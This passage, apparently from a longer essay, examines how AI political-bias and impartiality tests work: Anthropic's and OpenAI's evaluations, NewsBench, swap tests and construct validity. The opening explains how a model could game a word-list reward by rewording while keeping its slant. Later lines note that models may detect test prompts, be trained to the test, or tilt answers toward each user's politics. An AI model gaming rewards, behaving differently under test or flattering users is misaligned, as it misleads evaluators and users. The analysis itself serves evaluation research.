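Suppose the model writes that rent control was "disastrous" for San Francisco's supply of rental housing. The easiest way for it to earn a higher reward is to drop "disastrous". It could also replace the word with "deeply unfortunate", which isn't on the list. Adding a sentence about the tenants who stayed in their homes would lower the rate slightly by making the answer longer, but so would any sentence without a listed word, even an irrelevant one.

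Once a reply contains none of the listed words, the penalty is zero and can't improve it further. Both rent-control replies are already at zero, so the penalty doesn't favor either one, or a reply that includes both findings. If the quality rating doesn't reward fuller coverage either, the model's selection of findings can stay the same. It might even get worse, because a model that learns to avoid "lied" and "forged" may stop mentioning lies and forgeries. This follows from how the reward works, not from an experiment, but the softened MSNBC articles in the previous section show how easily a model can change an article's vocabulary and keep its argument.

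The score also becomes less informative after such training. Partisan phrases were a useful clue to a newspaper's politics partly because reporters weren't choosing their words to get a good score. A low score is much weaker evidence when the model has been trained to get one. Measures tend to become unreliable once people make them targets, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

Politicians choose their vocabulary deliberately too. In 2005 the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised candidates to say "personal accounts", never "private accounts", when they described President Bush's plan for Social Security, the public pension system, because far more Americans liked the idea of personalising the system than of privatising it. In the phrase list that Gentzkow and Shapiro compiled from that year's speeches, "personal accounts" is one of the most Republican phrases and "private accounts"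 one of the most Democratic. A newspaper could have moved its score to the left by replacing "personal accounts" with "private accounts", without changing what it told readers about the plan's effect on their pensions.

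## What do current tests of AI even-handedness measure?

Anthropic and OpenAI test their chatbots for political bias by sending them hundreds or thousands of political requests and using a second model, rather than a word list, to score the answers. The second model can detect a missing argument, which a word count can't, but its scores depend on how it interprets balance.

Both companies designed and graded their own tests, and both have commercial reasons to want good scores. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT works as a tool for learning only if people trust it to be objective. The US government is also an important customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That November, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting Claude's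 neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". In December the White House budget office issued guidance on writing the order's requirements into contracts.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test made of 1,350 paired prompts, requests alike except that they come from opposing sides. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policies, and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria:

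- *Even-handedness*: whether both answers are helpful and offer similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with caveats or sentences that begin with "however".
- *Refusals*: whether the model declines the request.

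In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick.

A pair of answers can be even-handed even if neither is balanced. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its answers. Two equally one-sided essays pass, which is sensible when users asked for them, but the score doesn't show whether someone who asks for an overview will get both sides.

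The comparison between companies was also uneven because Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts) during the test, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's included instructions to be politically even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make a substantial difference. GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions, although Gemini came first without any. For a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran its safety and bias tests both with and without the system prompt from its consumer website.

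Anthropic also acknowledges that the test mainly covers American politics, uses one short prompt at a time, and gives every topic equal weight, however much voters care about it. The choice of criteria also affects how many models pass. Almost no model would pass if both of its answers had to put "although" in the same place, but a test that compared only length would not detect that one answer used more persuasive language than the other.

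Newer models have since overtaken those scored in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. In October Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run news site, could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that figure.

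The site also ran 36 pairs of its own, using a grader from outside Anthropic. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 passed between 34 and 36 of them. These results are consistent with a 99 percent pass rate but can't confirm it, because a model with a true pass rate of 90 percent would still have a small chance of passing all 36.

A score of 99 percent leaves almost no room to detect further improvement. Scores on stricter tests are much lower. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 39.3 percent on the measure by Phan and colleagues. Opus 4.7 is an older model, so progress may explain some of the difference. But "even-handed 99 percent of the time" means little unless the reader knows how much two answers can differ and still pass.

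### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, for example, the charged liberal question describes the militarisation of the border as racist, the neutral one is about what role the border plays, and the charged conservative one describes an invasion. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer on five axes and gave it an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The grading was so strict that even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

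In OpenAI's October 2025 test, two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. The worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The models showed little bias when answering neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias when answering charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

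OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. If one reply in 1,000 concerned politics and one in 10,000 was politically biased, a tenth of the political replies would be biased.

The test mainly covers American English, although OpenAI says early results from other regions look similar. It also leaves out web search, so it could not have detected the partisan websites that NewsGuard found in chatbots' election answers.

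### Wording, coverage or judgment?

The eight criteria in the two tests examine different parts of an answer:

| Criterion | What counts against the model | What the grader inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness (Anthropic) | Giving one side's request more depth, engagement or evidence | Coverage, compared across two answers |
| Opposing perspectives (Anthropic) | Leaving out caveats and the other side's view | Wording and coverage |
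| Refusals (Anthropic) | Declining a request | A judgment about whether to help |
| User invalidation (OpenAI) | Dismissing the user's view, for example by putting it in scare quotes | Wording |
| User escalation (OpenAI) | Echoing and amplifying the user's political language | Wording |
| Personal political expression (OpenAI) | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | Wording |
| Asymmetric coverage (OpenAI) | Stressing one legitimate view or omitting others when the user didn't ask for one side | Coverage |
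| Political refusals (OpenAI) | Declining a political question without a good reason | A judgment about whether to help |

A model can avoid the penalty for personal political expression by attributing its opinion to someone else, as Tuchman's reporter did with the minister. "Rent control is a mistake" would be penalized, but "many economists consider rent control a mistake" might not be. To penalize the second statement, the grader would have to count it as asymmetric coverage.

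Refusals are the only judgments that either test measures directly. Neither test measures which party a model sides with in a dispute or how much proof it requires from each. A model could pass on all eight criteria and still, in a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, demand receipts only from the tenant.

Benj Edwards made a related criticism of OpenAI's test in Ars Technica in October 2025, arguing that its axes measure whether ChatGPT behaves like an opinionated person, not whether its information is accurate and unbiased. He is right about accuracy. If a balanced answer on rent control said that the number of renters in the affected San Francisco buildings fell by 50 percent, when it fell by 15 percent, none of the axes would penalise the mistake as such.

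The criticism is too strong for asymmetric coverage, though. To score that axis, a grader has to know which arguments and findings the answer could have included, so the axis does concern the quality of the information. Either rent-control reply could lose points on it for giving the other side only one sentence. But the axis applies only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist. Which viewpoints are legitimate is contestable, and OpenAI's test leaves that judgment to the grader and the people who wrote its instructions.

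The OvertonScore, which Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies less on the grader's judgment. It measures how many of the distinct viewpoints on a question an answer represents, as judged by people who hold them. A high score shows broad coverage, but not that the answer gives each view the weight its evidence deserves.

### Scoring accuracy separately

Accuracy and neutrality are quite different qualities. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 3,135 political prompts and scored each answer separately for neutrality, factual accuracy and quality of sources. To score neutrality, the grader first sorts the prompts into types, such as factual, loaded or normative, because a neutral response to a request for a one-sided speech differs from a neutral response to a question about values. The table shows the results for the models available on May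 10, 2026.

| Model | Answers judged neutral | Answers with no false claim | Average share of claims that were false | Lean of answers that favoured a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 3.07% | 4.9 left for each right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 4.30% | 12.7 left for each right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 0.85% | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 3.62% | 4.2 right for each left |

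GPT-5.5 was by far the most accurate model but came third for neutrality. Claude was almost as neutral as Gemini, but about four in ten of Claude's answers contained a false claim. A user who chose a chatbot by its neutrality score alone would not know how often its answers contained false claims.

Answer length affects these numbers. Claude made about 17 checkable claims per answer and Gemini about 11, so Claude had more chances to get one wrong. Grok made 19, and a smaller share of its claims were false than of Claude's, but slightly more of its answers contained at least one false claim.

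The last column is easy to misread because it leaves out neutral answers and those with no clear direction. A ratio of 15.5 to 1 could come from 31 left-leaning answers and 2 right-leaning ones, or from 620 and 40.

Forum AI, which built NewsBench, checked its graders against experts. The experts agreed with one another much less about whether claims were true (an agreement score of 0.39) than about whether answers were neutral (0.72). Most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ over how much support "most" requires. So accuracy scores also depend on contestable judgments. The high agreement on neutrality is partly due to the detailed rules the experts followed. Outsiders can't examine all of those rules because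 the full flowcharts are proprietary.

### Why two tests disagreed about ChatGPT

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly all of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Yet a study led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden found that OpenAI's model was the most balanced of the six it tested that summer (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*). The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

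| | Schaul | Bruinsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Political questions that people might ask a chatbot | Writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and policy briefs |
| Setting | American politics | Swedish politics, with prompts in Swedish |
| What the test recorded | Whether an answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both | How far a text was for or against the proposal |
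| OpenAI's model | Almost always left-leaning arguments only | Most texts neutral on 77 of 107 issues |
| Google's Gemini | Both sides in more than 90 percent of answers | Most texts neutral on 43 of 107 issues |

Different model versions may explain some of the discrepancy, but they can't explain all of it. The Chalmers team used a GPT version dated May 5, 2026, only seven weeks before the *Post* published its results. Versions may matter more for Gemini, because the Chalmers team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already old.

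The requests probably matter more. Asked directly whether the government should raise the minimum wage, a model may choose one side and defend it. A policy brief usually has a section on drawbacks, so a model that follows the conventions of the genre will produce some balance. The *Post* based its test on the earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which Americans also saw a strong left-wing slant in OpenAI's models. GPT's answers leaned left in NewsBench too, and appealed more to liberals in the study by Stray and colleagues. All of these tests used American questions. The Swedish result is the exception, and the sixteen-language study showed how much the language of a request can change where "neutral" text falls.

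Answer length could also make the results differ. A reply of two or three sentences may have room for only one argument, whereas the Chalmers team allowed up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), enough for several paragraphs. But the team kept texts that were cut off at the limit, so an essay with its counterarguments at the end could lose them and be counted as purely supportive.

Tests also differ in how they define balance. Bruinsma and colleagues counted a text as neutral if it was balanced, descriptive, explanatory or unclear. Suppose a model explains how a carbon tax works and mentions one benefit, lower emissions. Their classifier might label this explanatory and therefore neutral, while a test that counts arguments on each side would find one left-leaning argument and no right-leaning ones.

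Even the direction of Grok's lean differs between tests. Schaul found that Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. In NewsBench it leaned right when it took a side, and in the Swedish study it was closer to the conservative parties on several questions of migration, crime and gender. For example, it tended to support requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models were close to neutral on average. These findings could all be true of one model if its everyday answers contain slightly more left-leaning arguments but the answers that fail a neutrality test lean mostly to the right. In the Swiss referendum study, the models showed a similar change when they moved from a questionnaire to a ballot.

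### Neutral requests that aren't neutral

Some of the "neutral" requests in the Swedish study were worded in favour of the proposal. One was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The positive version differed only in being for an essay on why adopting it is a good idea. This wording probably helps explain why no model wrote mostly negative texts about any of the 107 proposals when given a neutral request.

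The results on gender suggest that the prompts' wording had a strong effect. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the models other than Grok averaged +0.827 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.789 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. The first proposal is progressive and the second conservative, so a consistent political position is unlikely to explain support for both. The models seem to have written in favour of whatever proposal the prompt named. Grok's scores are more convincing evidence of a political lean because it opposed the third gender (−0.459) and strongly supported the repeal (+1.922).

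Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested the effect of such wording directly. Researchers can easily produce thousands of prompts from templates with a slot for the issue, like those in the Swedish study, but the phrase in the slot has to fit every template and often carries an opinion. Chalkidis compared templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in the style of real users. Both sets covered six topics, and GPT-5.4 mini answered them.

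Across the supposedly neutral prompts, answers to templates averaged 0.48 points from neutral on a scale from −2 to +2, while answers to the more natural prompts averaged 0.07. The largest gaps were on climate change and the war in Ukraine. When users asked for information about the climate, the model leaned towards urgency by 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 with natural prompts. The template referred to "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which assumes that the problem needs a response. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern.

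The natural prompts were also more realistic than the templates. Three people compared prompts side by side and ranked the natural prompts about as likely as real ones to have come from a user, and the templates as less likely. Models distinguished the templates from the other prompts even more clearly than the people did. A model that detects a test might answer differently, though Chalkidis didn't examine whether this happened.

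These findings show that two researchers could test the same model on the same topics and report very different political leanings. They don't establish 0.07 as the models' true lean, because only two models were tested, one model wrote all the natural prompts, and a lean towards climate urgency may simply reflect the evidence.

The Swedish study's comparison with political parties has another problem. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) says that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, although none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. The distance is an average over the issues:

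> distance = average of |model's position − party's position|

The parties could only disagree completely (−2), disagree (−1), agree (+1) or agree completely (+2). A model that gave a balanced answer on every issue would score 0 each time. It would be at a distance of 1 from a party that always chose the milder options and 2 from a party that always chose the stronger ones, whatever their politics. So a balanced model can look closest to a party just because that party expresses its positions less strongly.

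### Testing in people's own accounts

Most of these tests send prompts to a model that has no information about the user, but ChatGPT can draw on a person's earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit run just before the November midterms. It used the personal ChatGPT accounts of 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted the same questions about candidates, government policy, voting and local election news from each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

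Repeating each question lets the researchers separate the effect of memory from random variation. Two graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on. The difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the scale) larger than the difference between two answers without memory. With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's party by 0.10 standard deviations.

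These effects are very small, and the analysis is preliminary. But surface checks would miss the slant, which seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

An average over all users could completely hide a slant toward each user's own politics. If a chatbot tilts its answers slightly left for Democrats and slightly right, by the same amount, for Republicans, the average is neutral even though neither group received neutral answers. The tests by Anthropic and OpenAI can't detect this because they don't include a user's history. The Chalmers team also left out user history but plans to study it.

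### What agreement between graders shows

All the large tests above use models to read the answers, because people couldn't read, for example, 148,302 Swedish texts in a reasonable time. Anthropic checked whether its scores depended on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 percent of the answer pairs, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 agreed on 94 percent. In a similar test with human graders, agreement was only 85 percent.

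High agreement is easy to reach when most answers pass. Across the six models in Anthropic's test, the average even-handedness score was about 90 percent. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree this often:

> 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82 percent

The model graders agreed 92 percent of the time, above the 82 percent baseline, so they were responding to something in the answers, but the margin is only 10 points. Consistent grading also doesn't show that the grades are correct. If neither model has learned that landlords lost rent under San Francisco's law, both will agree in passing an answer that omits it.

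Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only looked helpful and neutral and did not do what the user had asked. Staff found these mistakes by examining the graders' disagreements by hand, so they might have missed them if both graders had made the same mistake.

Graders can also agree on which of two texts is more neutral but disagree on whether either is neutral. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, four models rated articles about 1,394 politicians from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the model Grok wrote.

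| Grader | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

All four models rated Wikipedia more neutral, including Grok, though there is no obvious reason it would underrate its own encyclopedia, so the comparison is fairly convincing. The percentages are not convincing, because Claude rated Wikipedia mostly biased while DeepSeek rated it mostly neutral. Pass rates such as Anthropic's 99 percent also depend on the grader, and a stricter one could lower them without any change in the answers.

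The eight-part definition of neutrality in the graders' instructions had little effect on the ratings. When the researchers deleted it and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, 86 percent stayed exactly the same. They reasonably present this as evidence that their wording did not favour Wikipedia. It also suggests that the ratings depended mostly on standards of neutrality the graders already had. No people rated the articles, so the study does not show whether those standards match a reader's.

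Few tests check their automated graders against human judgment. Bruinsma and colleagues prepared 540 texts for two human coders, who had not finished coding them when the study appeared. Chalkidis used three graders from China, Europe and the United States but compared them only with one another. NewsBench has the best check, since its neutrality grader scored 0.85 against the experts' verdicts on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. This shows the grader can apply Forum AI's rules, which the company itself calls debatable.

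Hedged answers are harder to grade than others. In Chalkidis's study, the three graders' agreement score was 0.91 for answers to templates and 0.82 for answers to natural prompts, which were more hedged and nuanced. The study's neutral category also combines answers that present both sides, avoid taking a position or are truly ambivalent. If developers train models to hedge more, more answers will fall into this category, and graders will find it harder to tell a fair summary from an evasive answer.

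## What would a valid test of impartiality require?

A test of impartiality is reliable if it gives similar results each time and its graders agree, but it may still measure something else, such as politeness. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the quality its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities like anxiety, which nobody can observe directly.

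A school can check a multiple-choice spelling test by giving the same pupils a dictation, but there is no such direct check for a test of anxiety. For qualities like this, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, recommend predicting how people who have the quality should behave in many situations and checking whether the test scores fit those predictions. In their example, scores on a supposed test of anxiety rise with how much a student's palms sweat when he hears that he has failed an exam, and with how tense his friends think he is. The scores are almost unrelated to his social class and career plans, which makes it unlikely that the test measures ambition instead. No single result is decisive, and the evidence supports a degree of validity rather than a yes or no.

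Scores on one real test meant to measure students' skill at interpreting data also depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question. A test of AI impartiality that rewards hedging would have the same fault.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two general ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the quality it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can depend on something irrelevant (construct-irrelevant variance). A test of impartiality has the first problem if it never checks for omissions, and the second if courteous wording raises its scores. Messick also insists that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A score might justify saying that a model writes equally long answers for both parties, but not that it is impartial.

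In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to computer systems that make decisions about people. They warn against validating a new measure by comparing it only with other unvalidated measures. If two programs treat arrests as a measure of crimes, their scores will agree and share the same mistake. Two tests of impartiality that give calm prose higher scores would likewise seem to confirm each other.

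Many of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to compare AI models come with little evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent came with any argument that they measured what they were supposed to. Most included a definition of the quality being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

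### Seven requirements

For impartiality, these ideas lead to seven requirements.

| Requirement | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| A stated standard, group and respect | Scores that nobody can interpret |
| Swap tests that keep the evidence fixed | Verdicts that depend on who benefits |
| Questions with known answers, some favouring each side | False balance and false certainty |
| An independent list of relevant considerations | One-sided omissions |
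| Decisions as well as prose | A model that writes evenly and judges unevenly |
| Graders with differing views | Standards that only one side accepts |
| Fresh questions | Training to the test |

A valid test needs a standard specific enough that evidence could show the model doesn't meet it. "The model is fair" is too vague to test. A more specific standard is "When a dispute depends on whether someone paid for cleaning, the model requires the same proof from landlords and tenants." This identifies the group toward which the model should be impartial and the respect in which it should be impartial, as Gert's definition requires. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 percent of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of bias.

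Without a definition, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two people who disagree about whether "aggressiveness" includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the other that it doesn't. The same would happen if one reader of an AI test took "impartial" to mean equal space for both sides and another took it to mean space in proportion to the evidence.

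### Exchanging the parties

In a *swap test*, the tester exchanges the parties, keeps all relevant facts fixed and checks whether the judgment changes. For example, in one version of the deposit dispute the landlord has a dated receipt and the tenant has only her word, and in the other these positions are reversed. An impartial model should give the receipt the same weight in both versions.

Deciding which facts are relevant is harder than swapping the names. If the law requires landlords to justify their deductions, landlord and tenant aren't interchangeable, and an answer that requires more from the landlord may just reflect the law. The tester could then keep the roles and swap something that shouldn't matter, such as the parties' nationalities.

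Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, did this with countries. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits an act such as a war crime against another. Seven models with downloadable weights responded to scenarios twice, with only the countries' roles reversed. Places had generic names such as "Eastville", and the events took place in the future, so that models couldn't confuse them with real ones. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity and write a defence of each country.

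A model grader then compared the two answers in each pair. It gave from 0 to 3 points for differences in each of five respects: loaded wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and who was responsible. The maximum was 15. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so a raw total means little. Abboud and colleagues therefore compared countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, with controls, such as France and Germany or two fictional countries:

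> country effect = average score for countries in conflict or tension − average score for controls

The effect was positive for all seven models, ranging from 0.50 to 2.11 points. As a second check, the researchers reworded only a prompt's opening sentence and kept the countries the same. The answers still differed substantially, but swapping the countries added another 1.24 points. For some models, much of the unevenness came from refusing the task, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries.

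The grader read every pair in both orders, a second grader from another company rescored all the pairs, and both graders rescored a subset with the countries' names hidden. Hiding the names made little difference, so the graders' associations with the countries can't explain much of the result.

The total counts differences in either direction, so a model that favoured Russia in one scenario and Ukraine in the next would score high even though it was erratic rather than partial. The control countries don't remove this problem, since a model might be more erratic about the countries people argue about most. The grader also recorded which country each difference favoured. If the differences consistently favoured the same country, that would be better evidence of partiality than a high total.

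A swap test also needs more than one wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight models a political questionnaire in 300 configurations, varying features such as language, instructions, answer format and the order of the options. The instructions, language and format all strongly affected a model's measured political position. A tester using only one configuration might therefore report a gap between parties that would not appear in another.

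### Separating tone from substance

Calm wording and impartial judgment often occur together, so a test that detects only calm wording can look successful. To find out which of them a test responds to, a tester has to vary them separately. Cronbach and Meehl consider an experimental intervention of this kind more powerful evidence than simply repeating a test. For the deposit dispute, it could work like this:

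1. Write several hundred disputes, each in two versions with the parties exchanged.
2. Decide every dispute by an impartial rule, which requires a receipt from both parties, and again by a partial rule, which requires one only from the tenant.
3. Write up each decision in calm language and again in blunt language, with the same verdict, reasons and degree of confidence.
4. Run the test on the four sets of decisions and compare its scores.

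The tester knows which sets are partial because she chose the rules. The table shows invented scores for three tests, where 100 means perfectly impartial.

| | Impartial, calm | Impartial, blunt | Partial, calm | Partial, blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 91 | 89 | 42 | 40 |
| Test B | 90 | 55 | 84 | 49 |
| Test C | 90 | 88 | 88 | 45 |

Two subtractions summarise each row:

> effect of substance = average of the impartial sets − average of the partial sets
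>
> effect of tone = average of the calm sets − average of the blunt sets

For Test A, the effect of substance is 90 − 41 = 49 points and the effect of tone is 66.5 − 64.5 = 2 points. It passes because its score changes with substance but hardly at all when only the tone changes. For Test B, the effect of substance is 72.5 − 66.5 = 6 points and the effect of tone is 87 − 52 = 35 points, so it mainly measures tone. A developer who relied on Test B would prefer a polite model that cheats tenants to a rude one that doesn't.

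Test C shows why the averages aren't enough. Both of its effects are 22.5 points on average, but it detects partiality only in blunt text. Its score differs by just 2 points between the two calm sets, so it fails on the kind of text that chatbots usually produce.

A valid test needs two versions of every dispute, with the evidence on a different side in each. Consider an impartial rule and a partial rule that favors landlords. If only the landlord has a receipt, both rules lead to the same verdict in the same words, so this version alone can't distinguish them. If only the tenant has a receipt, she wins under the impartial rule, but the partial rule gives the landlord's word as much weight as her receipt.

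Writing the calm and blunt versions is the hardest part, because some changes of tone also change the claim. "The landlord may have been mistaken" makes a different claim from "The landlord lied." The writer can change courtesies and emotive adjectives but must keep any hedge that reports real uncertainty. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should confirm that the two versions make the same claims. The blunt version must also be equally blunt to both parties. A model that is rude only to tenants is partial in how it addresses people, and a good test should detect this.

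### Known answers and missing considerations

A model that answers every question with "the evidence is mixed" treats all parties alike and will pass any swap test. To detect this, a test needs questions with known answers, including answers that each side would dislike. It also needs questions on which the evidence really is mixed, because a model can make the opposite mistake, *false certainty*, and say that one side is right when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

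Suppose a model answers 300 questions about housing. The evidence clearly supports the tenants' movement on 100 of them and landlords on another 100, and it is mixed on the rest. The model wrongly reports mixed evidence on 10 of the questions where the evidence supports tenants and on 30 of those where it supports landlords. It therefore gives false balance three times as often when the evidence supports landlords. A single accuracy figure for all 300 questions would not show this difference.

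Established research can supply some of the answers, but a model may have memorised the best-known findings. The tester could instead invent both the policy and the evidence, such as a rent law in a fictional town and eight studies of it, six of which find that the supply of housing fell. In a second version, those six studies have the same size and quality but find that supply rose. The evidence is then equally strong in both versions but favours opposite sides.

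To detect omissions, a tester needs a list of what an answer could have included, and the list has to come from outside the models. Covered tenants, newcomers, landlords and builders could each list what they think matters about rent control before anyone reads an AI answer. Specialists would then mark which points are well supported and important enough to change a reader's conclusion. A list built from the models' answers would repeat any omission the models share. For example, both rent-control replies left out the rent that landlords lost, so a list based on them would leave it out too.

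A hundred-word answer can't cover the whole list, so a low count isn't a fault in itself. A valid test would measure how often each important point appears across many answers, and whether the omitted points mostly help the same side.

### Decisions, graders and fresh questions

A model's answers and its decisions can differ in how balanced they are, as the Meta and Swiss studies found, so a test should also ask for verdicts, grades and rankings. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' votes on motions with the recorded votes of real parties. This bases the test on real political choices, but it shows which parties a model resembles, not whether it is impartial, because the parties themselves aren't impartial. A tester could add a swap by presenting the same motion twice, naming a different party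 as its sponsor each time.

Someone has to grade the written answers, and model graders can be consistently wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's criteria to model graders, separates random errors, which make scores inconsistent, from systematic errors, which bias the scores. More grading reduces random error but does not remove a bias the graders share. Graders who disagree about politics are more likely to expose that bias, because each will look for omissions that the others would forgive.

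Goldfarb and colleagues recruit experts from across the political spectrum for this reason. They also tested whether a capable model could work out good standards for sources without such experts, by having two AI coding agents write their own rules for rating citations. The agents' agreement scores with the experts on bad sources were only 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for a grader built on the experts' standards. The comparison favours Forum AI's method, because its own experts supplied both the standards and the correct answers. But it does show that model graders don't simply arrive at the experts' standards on their own.

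Forum AI resolves its experts' disagreements into one correct label for each answer. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might set different targets, and that a single label hides real ambiguity. The two experts' agreement on whether an answer leaned left or right was 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67. A test of impartiality should therefore report each group of graders' scores separately. If conservatives pass 95 percent of a model's answers and progressives pass 60 percent, reporting only the average of 77.5 percent would hide their disagreement.

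Fresh questions matter because developers can train models on old ones, deliberately or not. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem with coaching for intelligence tests. The higher score is real if coaching also improves a pupil's schoolwork, but if it improves only test results, the test is a poor measure of what it is meant to measure. By analogy, a developer who trains a model on published swap tests should check it on new kinds of dispute. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions out of public view. Forum AI publishes none of its test questions and aims to replace 35 percent of them each round.

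If test questions are kept secret, outsiders can't tell whether they are slanted, as were the "neutral" Swedish prompts that favoured the proposals they named. A tester could reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions once it is no longer in use, or by letting critics from several sides inspect the current set in confidence.

### How many cases does it take?

Small gaps between two sides require large samples. Take borderline disputes, in which the party who holds a particular piece of evidence wins about half the time. A tester wants to know whether landlords who hold it win five percentage points more often than tenants who do. The usual approximation for the number of cases on each side is:

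> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Suppose a tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real five-point gap (z = 0.84) and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm (z = 1.96). With a win rate of 50 percent, the tester needs about 1,570 cases per side, or 3,140 verdicts in all. For a ten-point gap, about 390 cases per side would be enough.

The cases have to be independent. Running one dispute 1,570 times shows how consistently a model decides that dispute, not how it treats landlords in general. Disputes written from the same template also tend to produce similar verdicts, even when they differ slightly. Abboud and colleagues accounted for this by calculating their margins of error from whole scenarios instead of individual pairs.

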